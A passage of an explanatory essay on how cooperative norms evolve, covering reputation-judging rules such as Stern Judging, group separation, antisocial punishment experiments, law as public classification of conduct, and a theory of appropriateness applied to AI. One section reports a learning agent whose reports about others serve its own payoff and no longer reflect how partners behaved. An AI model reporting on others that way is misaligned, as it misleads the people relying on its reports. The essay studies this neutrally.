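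Groups can limit the damage by avoiding each other. Suppose people from the same group always interact, but people from different groups interact only with probability ω. This multiplies the second part of the condition for growth by ω. If *b* is twice *c* and ω is one half, Stern Judging's advantage over Shunning rises from 0 to 0.87 − 0.5 × 0.87, or about 0.44. Strong separation can also keep cooperation stable under Stern Judging with as many as five groups.

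But once groups begin to separate, they tend to separate further. In the model, a newcomer's habit of keeping more to their own group can always spread among people who mix more, unless outsiders offer more valuable help. The village would keep cooperating, but Marta's friends and Viktor's would have less and less to do with each other.

### The winner changes when opinions are private

Stern Judging succeeds because members of each group agree with one another. Kessinger and colleagues also tried a version in which people who change groups adopt the new rule but keep their own opinions. In that version, Stern Judging did poorly, and Simple Standing beat the other three rules over a range of benefits.

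Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, let many more rules compete under private assessment. They considered all 2,080 distinct strategies that combine a rule for acting with a rule for judging, where both rules can depend on the donor's and the recipient's reputations. They ran about 550 million simulations, each with a million donation games, to find out which strategies could replace which.

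In a single population of 50 agents, cooperation stayed below 20%. Strategies such as L1 could replace agents that never help, but agents that always help then replaced those strategies, much as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, and the agents that never help soon returned. Earlier work had shown that Simple Standing can resist rare newcomers once everyone uses it, but it seldom becomes common because it spreads poorly among agents that never help.

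Cooperation did much better when the population was split into many groups of 50. Agents played only within their group and mostly copied fellow members, but sometimes copied outsiders. Almost full cooperation then evolved under a wide range of conditions. A few groups still consisted of agents that never help, and their presence stopped agents that always help from taking over everywhere.

Under L1, the most successful rule, onlookers who disagree about Iris still agree about anyone who helps her. When Murase and Hilbe allowed only simpler strategies that ignore the donor's own reputation, cooperation usually stayed below 50%, even with groups.

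In Kessinger and colleagues' study, members of a group share opinions but deal with outsiders, while in Murase and Hilbe's, they deal only with one another and may disagree. The rule that evolution favours therefore depends on how people form opinions and whom they meet.

### Judging others as one acts

Most of these studies use only the donation game. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) looked for standards that also work in other games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to clear it, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck.

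Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search for the leading eight covered 4,096 combinations of a strategy and an assessment rule. Peña and colleagues also let the rule depend on what the other person did. This gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rules, and pairing each with 16 strategies produces 1,048,576 combinations.

Each combination has two scores, both calculated with a 2% error rate in both acting and judging. The first is how often its followers cooperate. The second is the share of possible payoffs for which no rare alternative strategy does as well, averaged over the three kinds of game.

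A cluster of 1,024 combinations stood out on both scores. Under all of their strategies, a player in good standing cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. Their assessment rules are consistent with those strategies: if the partner follows the strategy, a player who also follows it gets a good reputation, and a player who doesn't gets a bad one. Among the leading eight, only L2 and L6 (Stern Judging) belong to this cluster.

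Image Scoring fails the consistency test because its followers condemn refusals that they would make themselves. Peña and colleagues explain that reputations are useful when they direct cooperation towards those who follow the same strategy. Under an inconsistent rule, agents using some other strategy have reputations at least as good as those of the rule's own followers, so they can benefit from help meant for those followers.

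When errors become very rare, only 256 combinations remain stable in every game that Peña and colleagues considered. They use the same strategy:

| | Partner is good | Partner is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Player is good** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Player is bad** | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Peña and colleagues call this strategy contrite because a player in bad standing makes amends by cooperating with anyone. L2 is the simplest of the 256.

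Contrition can spread in a population that uses Stern Judging if the players are in a snowdrift game. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives 0, while a lone cooperator gets 3 and the partner gets 6. When two players in bad standing meet, both defect and get 0, but this restores their good standing, so each can expect 5 in the next round. A contrite newcomer in the same position cooperates and gets 3. Under Stern Judging, this leaves the newcomer in bad standing, so the next partner defects, and the newcomer cooperates again and gets another 3. Over the two rounds, the newcomer gets 6 and the others get 5.

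Under L2, a bad player who refuses to make amends gets 6 from a contrite partner but stays in bad standing. The player then gets 3 while regaining a good reputation, for a total of 9 over two rounds. A contrite player gets 5 in each round, for a total of 10.

Peña and colleagues assume public assessment, which favours Stern Judging in particular. They also keep the assessment rule fixed while testing alternative strategies, so their results show which strategies work with which assessment rules, but not which rule would displace another.

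Very different standards can also be consistent. In one consistent combination, players in bad standing restore their reputations by defecting against everyone. Peña and colleagues compare this to honour cultures, in which people may lose respect if they fail to answer an insult. The combination is stable in all their snowdrift games and stag hunts, but not in every prisoner's dilemma.

### Agents that learn what to report

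In all these models, agents choose from a list of rules that researchers wrote beforehand. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) instead trained an agent to learn for itself how to act and what to report about others. In their version of the donation game, a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1. The recipient then adds a number from 0 to 1 to the donor's public record, which later partners can read. The learning agent is not told whether a high number is good, and its only reward is its own payoff.

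The agent has to trace the effects of its choices through other agents. If it gives more today, the recipient may report more favourably, and a stranger who reads the report may be more generous tomorrow. Lin and colleagues' method does this in four steps:

1. The agent plays some games and records how much others give and what they report.
2. It trains models to predict each opponent's gifts and reports.
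3. It replays the same sequence of meetings, with these models in place of the real opponents.
4. It calculates how a small change in its own gifts or reports would alter its total payoff, and adjusts both in the direction that pays more.

The fourth step multiplies the effects along each chain and adds up the chains. Suppose that giving 1 unit more would raise the recipient's report by 0.8, that each unit of report raises the agent's average record by 0.5, and that each unit of record raises the next partner's gift by 0.75. If *b* is 5 and *c* is 1, this chain returns

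5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.5

for each unit given. The agent gains 0.5 on balance, so it should give more.

In the main test, the agent had two opponents, one that never gave anything and one that gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high. The agent could therefore profit by raising both its own reputation and the second opponent's. It learned to do both and reached 99% of the payoff available from full cooperation. Agents trained with two other learning methods ended up giving almost nothing to anyone.

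When each pair met only once in each role per episode, the agent's payoff fell to 79% of the reference level, and it sent the same report whatever the donor had done. It still gave different amounts to different partners, so an agent can learn whom to help without learning to tell others anything useful about its partners.

The agent used even its more informative reports to raise its own payoff, so they reflect what it wanted others to believe, which may differ from how well a donor behaved. Because the opponents kept the same policies throughout, the experiment shows that an agent can adapt to an existing standard, not that a population of learners would create one. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Anastassacos and others, in which a whole population of learners started cooperating only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or an extra reward for playing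 well against a copy of oneself.

### When people punish those who contribute

People can also enforce a standard by punishing those who break it, but some punish generous people too. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. Players in teams of four each received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Players could then pay 1 token to make another player lose 3.

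In some cities, participants punished almost only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors as much as low ones. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from 18.0 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens. In some places, participants punished high contributors so heavily that it canceled the usual benefit of allowing punishment.

Suppose Jonas contributes 20 tokens and his three teammates contribute 5 each. The pot holds 35 tokens and pays 14 to each player, so Jonas ends with 14 and the others with 29 each. If a teammate pays to punish him and he contributes only 5 next time, everyone ends with 23, so the teammate earns 6 fewer tokens a round than before.

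Revenge is one explanation. People who have lost tokens for contributing little may strike back at the high contributors they suspect of punishing them. Others may want to finish ahead, since paying 1 token to take away 3 improves their position relative to the target. Or they may think that someone who gives far more than everyone else is showing off or making the rest look bad. In that case, the punisher and the target have different ideas of what a good team member does.

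Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of high contributors in countries with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law. This correlation doesn't show why players punished them. To find out, researchers could ask players beforehand how much each person ought to contribute. If the punishers named low amounts, they were probably enforcing a different standard. If they named high amounts and still punished Jonas, revenge or rivalry would be more likely.

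### A public classification of conduct

Even people with good motives may fail to enforce anything if each punishes different conduct. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Hadfield and Weingast consider buyers who can discipline a dishonest seller only through a collective boycott, but who each have their own view of what counts as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution can coordinate the buyers by publicly classifying conduct as wrongful or not, even if it leaves all the punishment to them.

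Suppose two clients have a careless supplier. Boycotting lowers a client's payoff by 1. If both boycott, the supplier improves, which raises each client's payoff by 3. A client who expects the other to join with probability *p* gains on average from boycotting if 3*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is greater than one third. If the clients judge late deliveries differently, each may doubt that the other will act. A published rule that three late deliveries in a month justify a boycott gives each client a reason to expect the other to join.

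A public list of reputations lets people share opinions of particular agents, but a classification of acts as wrongful or not can work even when their opinions differ. Viktor can privately think a refusal was justified and still know that the village treats it as wrongful. However, buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model must find the classification close enough to their own views to be worth supporting. A buyer has little reason to join a boycott on someone else's behalf if the acts they complain about themselves never count as wrongful.

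The institution also needs rules that people can understand and apply to new cases. If the village council decided every dispute by mood, nobody could use its verdicts to predict which refusals their neighbours would punish next month. But a clear rule can still be a bad one, since a clear rule against contributing more than 5 tokens would make it easy for people to coordinate on punishing Jonas.

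### Living together without shared values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a society needs shared values underlying its rules. In their view, societies contain disagreements that argument cannot remove, and they hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They reject the idea that all disagreements are misunderstandings about an objective that everyone would share on reflection.

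Their theory centres on appropriateness, the sense of what one should do or say in a given setting. It defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that expresses approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. Behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it across a large group of strangers. Norms can be explicit, like laws, or implicit, like how close to stand to someone in conversation.

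A later version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), describes how individuals follow such norms. A person in effect asks "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" and completes the pattern from memory and context, much as a language model continues a text, without having to compare payoffs. A villager might help with Iris's harvest because neighbours there help with harvests. Two villages with different habits could both run smoothly.

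Leibo and colleagues' view is very different from models in which people copy whoever earns more. They hold that the content of norms is largely arbitrary and that different societies develop opposing standards that work equally well. They accept that incentives matter, but claim that pattern completion can explain the effects of incentives more simply and can also explain where preferences come from.

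The claim of simplicity is hard to assess because a brain that works like a language model already contains a lot of culture, and the theory explains little about how that culture first arose. The theory also accommodates almost any norm, so it is less useful for predicting which one will win. Kessinger and colleagues' model makes a definite prediction that researchers could find to be wrong.

Leibo and colleagues also apply the theory to AI. A comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service program should behave differently, and people disagree about how either should behave. Leibo and colleagues worry that aligning AI with one set of values may mean one group imposes its values on others. In their view, an agent that works in several communities needs to recognise which standards apply and respond to correction.

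They also acknowledge that a sense of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. If a community regularly punished generous people, contributing little would be a norm by their definition. Their theory could explain why people conformed, but Jonas would need another argument to show that the norm should change.

### One standard or many?

The best argument for a single standard is that disagreement harms even people who all want to cooperate, as it did in the divided groups using Stern Judging. Kessinger and colleagues suggest that this harm may help explain why states gradually replaced competing religious and local authorities. A trader who faces a single court knows what it will punish and doesn't have to satisfy several courts whose demands may conflict.

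But different models support different standards, and which standard works best also depends on the environment. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* models a shared resource that cooperation restores. As the resource runs down, helpers give up less and refusers lose more. The paper finds that lenient rules can do well when conditions stay fixed and resources are poor, while strict rules are crucial when the resource responds to what people do. A fishing village and a farming village could therefore have good reasons to judge the same refusal differently, and at least one of them might be worse off if both had to adopt the same rule.

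Real societies have not converged as the simplest models predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* reports that norms seem to exist in every culture but differ in what they require. Kessinger and colleagues acknowledge substantial variation in how people judge reputations. These differences may mean that different rules suit different places, but they may also mean that switching rules is slow or burdensome, so variation alone doesn't show that every surviving rule serves its followers well.

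The case for convergence is strongest where people depend on each other's judgments. Two villages that trade grain need to agree on what counts as a late delivery, because a merchant can't plan if each village has its own undisclosed deadline. They have much less need to agree on whether Jonas owed Iris a day's work. They could write a common rule for trade and keep their own rules for neighbours, which would give them most of the benefit of a shared standard with less to agree on.

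They would still have to decide which disputes fall under the common rule. If Jonas's refusal delayed a grain shipment, the buyers in the other village would call it a trade matter, and his neighbours might say it was nobody else's business.
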